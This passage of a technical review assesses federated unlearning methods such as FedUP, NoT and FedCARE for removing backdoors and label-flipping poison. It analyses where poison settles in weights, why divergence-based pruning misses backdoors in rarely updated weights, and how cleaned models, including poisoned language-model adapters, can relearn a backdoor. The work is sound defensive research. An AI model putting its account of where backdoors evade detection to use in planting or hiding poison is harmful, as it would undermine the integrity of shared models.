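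If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, forgetting the client's data would also damage shared knowledge. The client removes the part of $g_{\text{tar}}$ that lies along $g_{\text{ref}}$:

$$d = g_{\text{tar}} - \frac{\max(0,\ g_{\text{tar}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}})}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{tar}} = (4, 2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 1)$. Their dot product is 6 and the squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, so the client subtracts 3 × (1, 1) from $g_{\text{tar}}$ and moves along (1, −1). A small step in this direction still raises the error on the client's own data but leaves the error on the artificial images roughly unchanged. If the dot product is zero or negative, there is no conflict and the client uses $g_{\text{tar}}$ as it is.

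The protection is exact only for very small steps, so the client recalculates both gradients at every step. It also depends on how well the artificial images represent what the benign clients know. Because these images come from the poisoned model, the generator could learn to put the trigger on images of the attacker's chosen class, and the projection would then protect the backdoor. This evidently didn't happen in Li and colleagues' backdoor test, where attack success fell to zero.

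The larger difficulty is that the departing client has to run all this on the data it wants the model to forget. That makes sense for a client exercising a legal right to erasure, but an attacker would refuse, or would run it on clean data and make the model forget something useful.

The server could use the projection without the attacker's help. Before subtracting a direction in FAUN, it could remove the part that would raise the error on artificial images. The clean data that FAUN already requires would serve the same purpose as those images, and it wouldn't come from the poisoned model.

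### What each method requires

A method can both undo an update and locate the poison. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DPUL, which searches the stored history for weights to which the departing client made much larger updates than the other clients did. It returns each of these weights to an earlier value, from before that client's influence became large. It would find weight B even if the attackers had stopped changing it long ago, because the old updates are still on record. A second network then alters the remaining weights, and the server retrains the model on a small dataset of its own.

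| Method | What the server keeps | Data the server needs | What the removed client must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | Every client's updates, by default from every second round | None | Nothing |
| FedRecover | Every global model and every client's updates | None | Nothing |
| DPUL | The history of global models and client updates | A small dataset | Nothing |
| NoT | Nothing | None | Nothing |
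| PUF | Nothing | None | Train for one last round |
| FAUN | Every client's last ten updates | A small clean dataset | Nothing |
| FedCARE | The generator | None | Run the unlearning on its own data |
| FedUP | The latest round of updates | None | Nothing |

All of them except DPUL also need the remaining clients to keep training.

NoT has the lightest requirements. It needs only the global model to negate a layer, so it could easily work with secure aggregation. PUF could too if the departing client reversed the sign of its own update before sending it, but a server couldn't rely on an attacker to do that. NoT's advantage is smaller against attackers, because the server still has to identify whom to ban, and most ways of doing so involve inspecting individual updates.

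## Does disagreement between clients mark the poisoned weights?

Unlike NoT, which disturbs a whole layer, FedUP has to locate the poison, because it zeroes only a small share of the weights and uses the divergence score to select them. FedUP removed the poison in Romandini and colleagues' experiments, but the server had also discarded the attackers' latest models, and the benign clients had retrained the pruned model. We therefore can't tell from this success alone whether the score picked out the right weights.

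### Shared, contested and unopposed weights

The weights of a poisoned model fall roughly into three kinds. A shared weight has a value that suits both benign and malicious clients. A contested weight has a compromise value that both groups keep trying to change. An unopposed weight matters to the attackers but doesn't affect how the model performs on the benign clients' data, so benign updates don't counteract the attackers' changes to it. Romandini and colleagues describe only shared and contested weights.

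| Kind of weight | Benign update | Malicious update | Gap between groups | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | None | None | None | Little or none |
| Contested | Towards the benign value | Towards the attackers' value | Large | Yes |
| Unopposed, still moving | None | Towards the attackers' value | Shrinking | Growing |
| Unopposed, settled | None | None | None | At its greatest |

The last row follows from the formula for settled weights. The gap equals the benign clients' pull divided by the malicious share of clients, so the gap is zero when that pull is zero, however far the attackers have moved the weight.

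An unopposed weight does show a gap while the attackers are still moving it. Weight B, from the comparison of zeroing and subtracting, had risen from 0.10 to 0.50, and each attacker was still sending +0.04. Those numbers fit attackers who want the weight at 0.58 and move their own copies halfway there each round. With three attackers among ten clients, the global weight moves 15% of the remaining distance each round.

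| Rounds of poisoning so far | Value of weight B | Gap | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.106 | 0.0042 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.009 | 0.00005 |

The gap is always half the distance the attackers still have to move the weight, so it measures the poison yet to be added. After 20 rounds they have almost finished, and the score is nearly zero. Contested weight A, which settled at 0.30 with a gap of 0.50, keeps a score of 0.075 for as long as the attack lasts, which is about 1,500 times the other weight's score at round 20.

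A small global weight lowers the score further. If weight B had a value of 0.05 instead of 0.50, with the same gap of 0.04, its score would be a tenth as large. This makes sense for a single weight, since zeroing a small weight changes little. But a backdoor could spread over many small weights, as Wu and colleagues suspected in their larger network, and FedUP would not prune most of them.

A weight can score zero even when benign and malicious clients disagree strongly about it. Suppose the seven benign clients pull a weight toward 0.60 and the three attackers pull it toward −1.40. It settles at 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × (−1.40) = 0. The gap is 1.0, twice that of weight A, but the score is zero because the global weight is zero. Missing this weight does no harm, since the benign clients will bring it back to 0.60 once the attackers have gone. But if FedUP overlooks a weight on which the benign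 clients don't oppose the attackers, they won't correct it later.

### What FedUP's measurements support

Romandini and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to see how much clients' changes overlap. After one round, they recorded what share of the weights in a deep convolutional layer each client had influenced. The clients influenced different sets of weights, with considerable overlap. A server therefore can't simply prune every weight the attackers influenced, which is a good reason to compare benign and malicious clients. The measurement doesn't show which changes carry poison.

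The plot of squared differences between the groups fits a model with a few contested weights and many shared ones, but it would look much the same if some of the weights near zero were unopposed. It also shows a network after one training round, whereas the argument for the score concerns a converged model.

The ablations are better evidence because they compare outcomes. Romandini and colleagues took backdoored models, removed the malicious clients and followed each model through ten recovery rounds. They averaged the results over several proportions of malicious clients and reported IID and non-IID data separately.

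In the first ablation, the server pruned nothing and relied on natural forgetting, which reduced the poison at first but didn't eliminate it. In the second, it pruned random weights, at rates set by the same guidelines as FedUP's, which removed some of the poison but not all. In the third, it pruned the weights with the highest magnitude in the malicious clients' models. This removed the poison, but benign accuracy typically took 8 to 10 rounds to recover and sometimes never fully recovered. FedUP needed one to three rounds in the same backdoor setting.

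In the third result, pruning the biggest weights in the attacker's model was enough to remove the backdoor. At the end of a round, that model is the global model plus one update, so unless the update is very large, the biggest weights in the two models are mostly the same. The server could therefore have found nearly the same weights without knowing who the attackers were.

Comparing the groups made recovery faster. The simplest explanation is that the server can use agreement between them to identify which large weights to spare, because the benign clients need those weights too. This is a weaker claim than saying that disagreement marks the poisoned weights.

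No ablation ranks the weights by the squared gap alone, without multiplying by the global weight. The two rankings selected different weights in the earlier five-weight example. If pruning by the squared gap alone removed backdoors as quickly as FedUP does, disagreement would explain most of FedUP's effect. If it did no better than random pruning, the size of the weights would matter more. Ranking by the size of the global weight alone would show directly how much the malicious models add, but no ablation does this either.

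### Poison that benign training leaves alone

How much unopposed weights matter depends on how often backdoors use them. *TrojanDam* argues that backdoors succeed in federated learning because benign updates conflict little with malicious ones in redundant neurons. It cites earlier studies in which a very small number of weights accounted for most of the average benign update, while most redundant weights barely changed.

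In the paper's own experiment, a backdoor concentrated in rarely updated weights reached an attack success rate of 66%, more than twice the rate of an ordinary backdoor after an equally long period of poisoning. This result shows how effective the backdoor became while the attackers were active, but not how long it lasted afterwards. However, the paper credits earlier work with making backdoors more durable using the same general approach.

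These are the weights that FedUP's score would miss once the attackers stopped changing them. Activation-based pruning, which looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean data, has a better chance of finding them. The comparison is still mildly encouraging for FedUP, because if an ordinary backdoor is less durable, some of it presumably lies in weights that benign clients do change. Romandini and colleagues tested an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of the image, so their results come from the easier case.

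Training settings also affect how strongly benign clients resist backdoors. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. They measured how long the success rate of four kinds of backdoor stayed above 50% after the attack ended. Raising the benign clients' learning rate, which sets the size of their training steps, from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened this time by 87% to 100%.

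So benign training does change the weights behind these backdoors, at least when it takes large steps. But it may do so only by accident, because large steps can disturb a delicate combination of weights. The benign updates would then vary from round to round instead of steadily opposing the attackers' updates, and the divergence score would have little to detect.

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gives benign clients a faint pull on every weight, even those their data doesn't use. Most of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed used it for benign clients. By a rough calculation, the most common settings shrink a weight by less than 1% per round. For weight B at 0.58, this is a pull of less than 0.006, compared with 0.15 for contested weight A. An unopposed weight would therefore still rank far below a contested one.

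### When benign clients disagree with one another

Non-IID data causes the opposite error, in which harmless weights show large gaps. Suppose the updates to one weight vary from client to client with standard deviation $s$, and poison shifts the malicious clients' average update by $b$. If the clients vary independently, the expected squared gap between $n_B$ benign and $n_M$ malicious clients is

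$$E[\text{gap}^2] = b^2 + s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_B}+\frac{1}{n_M}\right)$$

The second term is present even without an attack. With seven benign clients, three malicious ones and $s = 0.10$, it is about 0.0048. Weight B had a squared gap of only 0.0016 after 11 rounds, so a harmless weight of the same size would, on average, score about three times higher than weight B did in the table. Averaging over more clients shrinks this term, but the size of the smaller group limits how far it can fall. With a single attacker among the ten clients, the term rises to 0.011.

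Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, measured this kind of variation in real models. They compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous global model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. As they made the data more uneven by limiting how many classes each client held, the benign clients' weights became less similar to the global model's, and could end up less similar than those of clients training a backdoor.

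*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a newer measurement of 100 clients on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, one of which planted a backdoor. The malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than those of most benign clients and did not stand out in direction or distance. Benign clients with large, variable updates looked more suspicious, and detectors misjudged them more often.

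Defences that compare updates generally face this difficulty. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) describes benign updates under non-IID data as deviating significantly in direction and size, which makes it hard for defences to tell whether the data or a backdoor caused the deviation.

FedUP has an advantage over the detectors in these papers because it already has a list of attackers and because it averages each group, which cancels many individual differences. But averaging can't cancel whatever the attackers' clean data has in common. If the malicious clients hold most of the truck images, for example, the gap between the groups will be large on weights that help recognise trucks, and FedUP may prune those weights.

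Romandini and colleagues respond to non-IID data by pruning less. The server calculates the average cosine similarity between the clients' last layers, rescales the range from 0.5 to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1, and uses the result $z$ to set the pruning rate:

$$P = 0.14\,z^5 + 0.01$$

In the paper's experiments, the average similarity was 0.99 with IID data and 0.89 with non-IID data, so $z$ was 0.98 and 0.78. The formula then gives pruning rates of 13.7% and 5.0%, although the paper states the first as approximately 10%. A lower rate limits the damage from a misleading ranking, but if natural variation has pushed harmless weights to the top, the server will still prune those first.

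A better remedy might be to look for disagreement only where it is informative. To reduce false alarms in detection, *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares clients only on layers it identifies as critical to security, based on how the directions of updates diverge. FedUP prunes the same share of weights from every eligible layer, even where most of the disagreement comes from the clients' data.

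### A theorem about whole models

A theorem in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) appears to link poison to divergence more firmly. The paper proposes that a server train several models in parallel, each with its own random sample of clients. If the models diverge unusually far, the server flags possible poisoning.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all clients is malicious. Honest updates scatter around a common average, and malicious updates scatter around the same average plus a fixed bias $b$, which is now a list with one number for every weight. Two models start from the same weights, each averages updates from $n$ randomly chosen clients, and the server applies the averages with step size $\eta$. After one round, the expected squared distance between the models is

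$$E\|\theta^1-\theta^2\|^2 = \frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big[(1-p)V_h + pV_m + p(1-p)\|b\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\|b\|^2$ is the squared bias summed over all weights, and $V_m$ and $V_h$ are the variances of the malicious and honest updates, summed the same way. The bias makes the models differ because one usually draws more attackers than the other.

Without attackers, only the honest variance remains. Subtracting that case shows that poisoning increases the expected distance if

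$$(1-p)\|b\|^2 + V_m - V_h > 0$$

The condition can fail. For example, with $p = 0.3$, a squared bias of 1, a malicious variance of 1 and an honest variance of 2, the left side is 0.7 + 1 − 2 = −0.3, so poisoning brings the models closer together. This can happen when attackers coordinate to send nearly identical updates while honest clients' updates vary widely. The paper's introduction describes an increase in divergence as necessary, but its appendix correctly states that poisoning "does not unconditionally increase divergence".

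Even when the condition holds, a server can't use the theorem to choose which weights to prune, because the distance is a sum over the whole model. For example, a bias of 1 on a single weight adds as much to the expected distance as a bias of 0.01 on each of 10,000 weights. The server might still be able to detect an attack from the distance.

The same algebra works for a single weight if we replace the sums with that weight's own bias and variances. But two models give only one squared difference per weight, which can easily be close to zero or several times its expected value. FedUP's comparison is sharper because the server has the attackers' identities. Its expected squared gap contains the full $b^2$, whereas the theorem multiplies $\|b\|^2$ by $p(1-p)$, which is at most a quarter.

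Both formulas share a more basic limit because $b$ is the bias in the current round's updates, not the poison left by earlier rounds. Once an unopposed weight has settled, its $b$ is zero.

Behfar and Mortier's tests also suggest that divergence reveals abrupt attacks better than gradual ones. They simulated 100 clients that trained small language models on short prompts. They scored their detector by how often it ranked poisoned cases above clean ones, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score peaked at around 0.8 for attacks that enlarge the malicious updates, then fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. For attacks that drift slowly, it typically stayed between 0.3 and 0.45.

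### How to find out

Testing this directly requires knowing which weights hold the poison. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for methods that make language models forget personal details. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on one group's details could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random in advance. They then ran existing unlearning methods and checked which weights those methods changed.

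The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise in locating the right weights, and further attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct locations, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted those attacks. The results show that a method can produce the right outputs without having found the right weights, but they aren't direct evidence about FedUP, because these were language models trained without federated averaging.

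Researchers could adapt the test by restricting simulated attackers to a known set of weights, some of which benign clients update often and some rarely. They could then count how many weights FedUP prunes from each group. At a pruning rate of 10%, random pruning would remove about 10% of each group. FedUP should prune a much larger share of the often-updated weights if its score works as intended, and the count for the rarely updated weights would show how many of those it misses.

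In real systems, nobody assigns attackers the weights they poison, so a second test should start from an ordinary attack. Romandini and colleagues already trained the two models this test needs, one poisoned and one retrained without the attackers. If both runs start from the same initial weights and otherwise follow the same schedule, the weights that differ most between them are the obvious candidates for poison. In the ten-client example, weight B would end up 0.48 from its clean value and weight A only 0.30, so this test would rank weight B first, whereas FedUP ranks weight A first.

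This comparison needs a control, because the weights from separate training runs differ even without poison. A third run, without attackers but with the training examples in a different order, would show how much each weight varies anyway. Only differences well beyond that variation would count as effects of the attack. Researchers could then compare the weights that differ this much with FedUP's pruning mask, a random mask, and a mask based on weight magnitude alone.

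Agreement between FedUP and another scoring method would be weaker evidence. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* describes one such method, which selects the parameters most sensitive to the data the model should forget. If FedUP selected the same weights, both methods could still be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues call this kind of check circular because neither method provides an independent record of where the knowledge is.

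A weight may also change a lot without contributing much to the backdoor. To test whether the selected weights matter, researchers should measure attack success and benign accuracy immediately after pruning, before any recovery rounds. If the mask marks the poisoned weights, pruning them should reduce attack success much more than benign accuracy. Romandini and colleagues' main tables give results only after recovery, when natural forgetting may also have weakened the backdoor.

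The hardest test for FedUP would be a backdoor that benign updates don't oppose, in a model where the attackers have already planted it and now send ordinary updates. If the formula for settled weights is reasonably accurate, FedUP should remove this backdoor no faster than pruning by weight size alone, while pruning based on activations should still have a signal to use.

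## How much benign performance removal costs, and how much poison it leaves

Even with a perfect ranking of the weights, the server would still have to decide how many to prune. Zeroing too few leaves poison in the model, while zeroing too many means the benign clients have to reteach much of what the model knew, and they may not fully succeed. The server needs a rule that sets the pruning rate in advance, because it can't compare the poison left at different rates without triggered or mislabelled examples, which it doesn't have.

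### Choosing the pruning rate

Romandini and colleagues start from three considerations. The server can prune more when malicious updates stand out clearly from benign ones ($S$) and when the model recovers easily from damage ($R$). It has to prune more when natural forgetting ($E$) is weak. They combine these into

$$P \approx \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 R + \lambda_3 (1-E)$$

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the three $\lambda$ weights add up to 1. Taken literally, this would prune half of every layer whenever $S$, $R$ and $E$ were all 0.5, which is far more than any rate in the paper. It works better as a reminder of what matters than as a calculation.

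The three quantities are also hard to measure, so the researchers use the similarity between clients instead. They argue that all three favour heavier pruning when data is IID, because attackers stand out more against uniform benign clients, any client can restore what pruning removed, and a model that keeps receiving similar updates loses knowledge slowly. With non-IID data, the pruned knowledge may have come from a single client.

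The result is the rule from the previous section, $P = 0.14\,z^5 + 0.01$, where $z$ is the rescaled similarity. It keeps the rate $P$ between 1% and 15%. The table compares its output with the rates that worked best in the experiments.

| Data | Average similarity | $z$ | Rate the rule gives | Rate the paper states | Best rates in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID | 0.89 | 0.78 | 5.0% | about 5% | 3% to 6% |
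| IID | 0.99 | 0.98 | 13.7% | about 10% | 10% to 12% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap between 13.7% and 10% for IID data. Any similarity that rounds to 0.99 gives a rate between 13.0% and 14.3%, and a rate of 10% would need a similarity of about 0.96. The paper presents the experiments as support for the rule because the best rates were close to 10% and 5%. That is reasonable for non-IID data, but for IID data the best rate was always below the rate the rule actually gives.

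Another weakness is that the rule's pruning rate depends on how much clients train as well as on how uneven their data is. All clients start a round from the same global model, so their weights stay similar if they train only a little, whatever their data looks like. Suppose the clients' changes are unrelated to one another and to the starting weights, and a full round of training gives a similarity of 0.89. Halving the size of every change would raise the similarity to 0.97 and the pruning rate from 5% to 11%, even though the data is just as uneven. A server that uses a different learning rate or number of local passes would therefore need to recalibrate the rule.

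In the main results, Romandini and colleagues report the best pruning rate they found for each setting, to show what the method can do. A real server would have to rely on the rule instead. They say a slightly wrong rate makes little difference, because benign clients can repair excess pruning or remove leftover poison in a few more rounds of training. This is plausible, but the tables can't confirm it because they contain only the best rates.

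Abad and colleagues found that the developers of most backdoor defences had chosen their settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for unfamiliar situations. When the researchers ran defences with the default settings, attack success varied widely across several datasets.

### What FedUP removed, and at what cost

The experiments used 5, 10 or 20 clients, with 30% to 45% of them malicious. For label flipping, the clients trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. For the backdoor, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the attackers put the white square on 10% of their images. Every setting had an IID and a non-IID version, which makes 30 results in total, and the table shows five of them.

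| Attack and dataset | Clients (malicious) | Data | Malicious-data accuracy: before → after | Same, retrained model | Benign accuracy: before → after | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 20 (9) | Non-IID | 90% → 3% | 2% | 73% → 71% | 2 | 47 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 20 (9) | IID | 93% → 3% | 2% | 75% → 74% | 3 | 37 |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 20 (6) | Non-IID | 37% → 11% | 11% | 79% → 77% | 4 | 75 |
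| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 5 (2) | Non-IID | 54% → 20% | 21% | 83% → 82% | 2 | 19 |
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 5 (2) | IID | 73% → 5% | 4% | 84% → 88% | 1 | 22 |

After FedUP, accuracy on malicious data was within two percentage points of the retrained baseline in all 30 results. For label flipping, the differences went in both directions, as we would expect from chance. For the backdoor, accuracy was one point above the baseline in eight of ten results and equal to it in the other two. This suggests that a trace of the backdoor often survives, although one point is too little to be useful to an attacker.

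FedUP never lowered benign accuracy by more than two points, and in seven results accuracy rose. That compares well with Lockdown, which lowered it by 0.9 to 3.7 points in its developers' runs under attack. But there is reason to think FedUP could reduce accuracy by more than these results show.

The tables compare benign accuracy after removal with that of the poisoned model, but omit the retrained model's benign accuracy. Label flipping had probably lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, since accuracy rose by two to four points after removal in four of the five IID results. Retraining might have raised it further, in which case FedUP left the model less accurate than retraining would have.

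An average over all classes can also hide a large loss on one or a few classes. On CIFAR-10, a two-point fall in average accuracy could mean that the model lost 20 points on one class and nothing on the other nine. This is most likely with non-IID data, where pruning may remove something the model could learn from only one or two clients.

The models in the backdoor experiments were not very accurate even before removal. The ResNet-18 scored between 73% and 76%, while Li and colleagues, who developed FedCARE, got 80% from a retrained ResNet-18 on more uneven data. A better-trained model can lose more accuracy and may take longer to recover it.

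FedUP's tables give whole percentages with no measure of variation between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times per defence, benign accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half. FedUP's results are reassuringly consistent across many settings, but repeated runs would show whether the slight backdoor effect left after removal is real or just variation between runs.

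### A limit on recovery rounds

Romandini and colleagues propose an upper limit on the number of recovery rounds. If retraining takes $R^*$ rounds and the server prunes a share $P$ of the weights, then recovery should take at most

$$R_P \le \lceil R^* \times P \rceil$$

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. If retraining takes 47 rounds and the server prunes 3%, the limit is 1.41 rounded up, or 2, which is what recovery took in the first row of the table.

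The limit on recovery rounds fails in one case, although the paper says it holds in all of them. For label flipping on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 20 clients, six of them malicious, retraining took 75 rounds and the pruning rate was 3%. The limit is therefore 3 rounds (75 × 0.03 = 2.25, rounded up), but recovery took 4.

The one exception in 30 may matter because nine of the 15 results with non-IID data were exactly at the limit, so one more round would have put each of them over it. With IID data, recovery always finished at least one round early.

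This pattern suggests that the formula is least reliable at low pruning rates, because it accounts only for repairing pruning damage. Its limit on recovery rounds falls with the pruning rate and is zero when the server prunes nothing. But the recovery rounds also have to train out any poison that pruning missed, which takes longer when the server prunes less. In the ablations, where the server pruned nothing, ten rounds weren't enough. All four results at the lowest pruning rate, 3%, reached or exceeded the limit.

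The limit also depends on $R^*$, which the server can't determine exactly without the retraining that pruning is meant to avoid, though it could estimate it roughly from the length of the original training. The formula is less useful in practice than the measured result that recovery took one to four rounds in every case, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining.

### Comparisons with NoT and FedEraser

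NoT, which negates a layer instead of looking for poisoned weights, was much slower than FedUP in the same backdoor experiments. With IID data, NoT needed 5 to 15 recovery rounds, while FedUP needed 1 to 3, and the two methods reached the same benign accuracy in four of five settings. With non-IID data, NoT ran for 12 to 20 rounds, and its final benign accuracy was as much as two points lower than FedUP's.

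Four of the five non-IID runs with NoT lasted exactly 20 rounds and were still below their starting accuracy, so 20 was probably the maximum and may have stopped NoT too early. In tests by Khalil and colleagues, who developed NoT, it used 44% as much communication as retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 53% for a smaller network. If NoT took half as long as retraining in the FedUP experiments, it would need 12 to 28 rounds. FedUP would still be far quicker, but NoT's lower final accuracy is less certain.

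Differences of a point or two between FedUP and NoT don't mean much, because FedUP's own results differ by that much between the paper's tables for the same settings. With ten clients, four malicious, and IID data, FedUP ended at 73% in the main results and 75% in the comparison with NoT. With 20 clients, nine malicious, and non-IID data, it lost two points in the main results and none in the comparison.

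Romandini and colleagues ran a test without attackers so they could include FedEraser, which rebuilds the model from stored updates. Ten clients trained a small network on IID CIFAR-10 data, and the server then removed one of them.

| Method | Benign accuracy: before → after | Accuracy on the removed client's data: before → after | Recovery rounds | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | 56% → 56% | 76% → 56% | 20 | 54 MB |
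| NoT | 56% → 50% | 74% → 50% | 20 | 0.2 MB |
| FedUP | 56% → 56% | 74% → 56% | 3 | 2.7 MB |

All three methods made the model forget the client, since its accuracy on that client's images ended no higher than on images outside its training data. FedUP did so in a fraction of the time and without lowering benign accuracy. But the server pruned 30% of the weights, twice the rule's maximum. This shows that a model can recover quickly from heavy soft pruning, but not that a server following the rule would have done as well.

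FedEraser's storage grows with the number of rounds, whereas FedUP's grows with the number of clients. For a ResNet-18 and 20 clients, FedUP would need to store 21 copies of the model, or about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 45 megabytes for NoT. The server has to keep FedUP's copies only until the detector finishes.

### Whether NoT removes the backdoor

The comparison with NoT leaves out malicious-data accuracy. Romandini and colleagues explain that both methods effectively remove the malicious contributions, so they differ in speed. Li and colleagues also tested NoT and found that the attack success rate was still 38.6% after recovery, compared with zero for retraining.

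| Tests of NoT by | Dataset and network | Clients (malicious) | Data | Backdoor after NoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romandini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 to 20 (30% to 45%) | IID, and non-IID with $\alpha = 1$ | No figure |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 (1) | Non-IID with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Attack success 38.6% |
| Karimian and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 or 10 (1) | IID | Attack success 0.6% or 0.4% |
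| Khalil and colleagues | Caltech-101, vision transformer | 10 (1) | IID | Level with retraining |

Uneven data may explain some of the difference, because only Li and colleagues used a very low $\alpha$, but another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. They had every client delete its images of one CIFAR-10 class and used NoT to make the model forget the class, so no client could reteach it during recovery. The model still recognised 54.1% of the images in that class with non-IID data and 33.9% with IID data, so some of the knowledge survived negation in both cases. When Khalil and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Caltech-101, the figure was only 0.7%.

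The result also depends on what the server is trying to remove. In a variant of their experiment, Karimian and colleagues spread the poisoned images across all the clients, who then deleted them but kept taking part. With the same dataset and number of rounds, attack success after NoT ranged from 2.6% to 34.3%.

Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12.6% after FedEraser, which starts again from the untrained model and uses nothing from the attacker. The rebuilt model has no obvious way to inherit a backdoor, so part of that 12.6% is probably ordinary error or an effect of the implementation. If so, some of the 38.6% for NoT may have the same causes, but hardly all of it.

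On this evidence, NoT sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes leaves a substantial part of it. The FedUP experiments used fairly mild skew, so NoT may well have worked there, but the paper should have included the figures. Without them, we can't tell whether NoT was only slower than FedUP or also less effective at removing the backdoor.

### Whether recovery removes poison or restores it

In the FedUP paper, Romandini and colleagues expect the recovery rounds to strengthen the removal, because these rounds tune the model more closely to the benign clients. Li and colleagues disagree here too, warning that the same training can pull the model back towards its old state and restore what the server had removed.

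Benign clients can partly restore a backdoor even if they have no triggered images. Suppose the normal task depends on the sum of two weights, which should be 1, and the backdoor depends on the second weight being large. In the poisoned model, both weights are 0.5. The server finds the second weight and sets it to zero, so the sum falls to 0.5. The benign clients' error is equally sensitive to both weights, so training raises each by 0.25 and stops when they reach 0.75 and 0.25. The second weight regains half its original value because the normal task also depends on it.

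Li and colleagues define this kind of return, which they call rollback, by comparing directions. Let $\theta$ be the model before removal, $\theta^*$ the model just after it and $\theta^{*,r}$ the model after recovery. Rollback occurs when

$$(\theta^{*,r}-\theta^*)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*) > 0$$

which means that recovery has moved the model at least partly back towards its starting point. In the example, recovery changes the weights by (0.25, 0.25), the way back is (0, 0.5), and the product is 0.125.

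FedCARE counters rollback in two ways. The benign clients freeze every layer except the last, the classifier, so they can't rebuild old features in the earlier layers. The server then removes any part of the average classifier update that points back towards the old classifier. If the server applied this filter to both weights in the example, the second would stay at zero and training could raise the first to 1.

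On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the choice of recovery procedure made a large difference:

| Recovery after FedCARE's unlearning step | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary FedAvg | 45.8% |
| Server filter, no frozen layers | 29.6% |
| Frozen layers, no server filter | 20.7% |
| Both | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 36.6% for the second row, which doesn't change the order.) The unlearning step was the same in all four cases, so the recovery procedure must explain the difference. But the table doesn't give attack success before recovery. Unlearning may have removed the backdoor and recovery brought it back, or the backdoor may have survived unlearning and only the more restrictive recovery procedures suppressed it. The first explanation is more likely, because FedCARE's unlearning step directly raises the error on the attacker's images.

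Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also observed, in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, that models tend to return to their original state during recovery. In their method, FedOSD, each benign client removes any part of its update that would move the model back toward the original. When Li and colleagues tested FedOSD, it also ended with an attack success rate of zero. However, both methods have the departing client raise the model's error on its own data, so some of their success may depend on help that an attacker wouldn't give.

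A server running FedUP couldn't use these protections unchanged. Weight A in the ten-client example stood at 0.30 when the server zeroed it, and the benign clients should take it to 0.60, passing 0.30 on the way. Their training therefore counts as rollback, even though it is the intended repair. If weight A were the whole model, the filter would hold it at zero permanently. Freezing the earlier layers would be worse, because FedUP prunes those layers and relies on the benign clients to repair them.

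FedUP used ordinary FedAvg for recovery, and malicious-data accuracy stayed close to the retrained baseline. So ordinary recovery doesn't always restore the poison, at least in the one to four rounds these experiments lasted. The poison might take longer to return. The paper's ten-round plots cover only ablated versions of FedUP.

The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on the weights involved. Recovery moves weights away from their poisoned values where training on benign data counteracts the attackers' changes, but it can move them back where the poisoned values also suit the normal task. The FedUP experiments had many attackers and mild skew, while Li and colleagues had one attacker and strong skew, so neither set of results is much evidence about the other's conditions.

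### Whether removed backdoors can return

Even if attack success stays low after recovery, the model may still contain enough of the backdoor for someone to revive it. Researchers have tested this by training a cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and measuring how quickly it relearns the attack.

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested defences on language models with poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a model. Several defences cut attack success to zero. But after Fu and Gao trained the cleaned adapters for one pass on five poisoned examples, attack success returned to between 92% and 100% for Fine-Pruning and most of the other defences they tried.

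This would prove little if any model could learn the attack from five examples, so Fu and Gao also started from a clean model. Its attack success was still zero after one pass over the examples but reached 100% after two. Attack success after one pass is therefore a useful measure of what the defences left behind, but after two passes it is almost uninformative. An adapter trained only on benign data was harder to poison, with 42% attack success after two passes, so a cleaned adapter should ideally resist at least that well. Fu and Gao's own defence came close in their larger test, with zero attack success after one pass and 43% after two.

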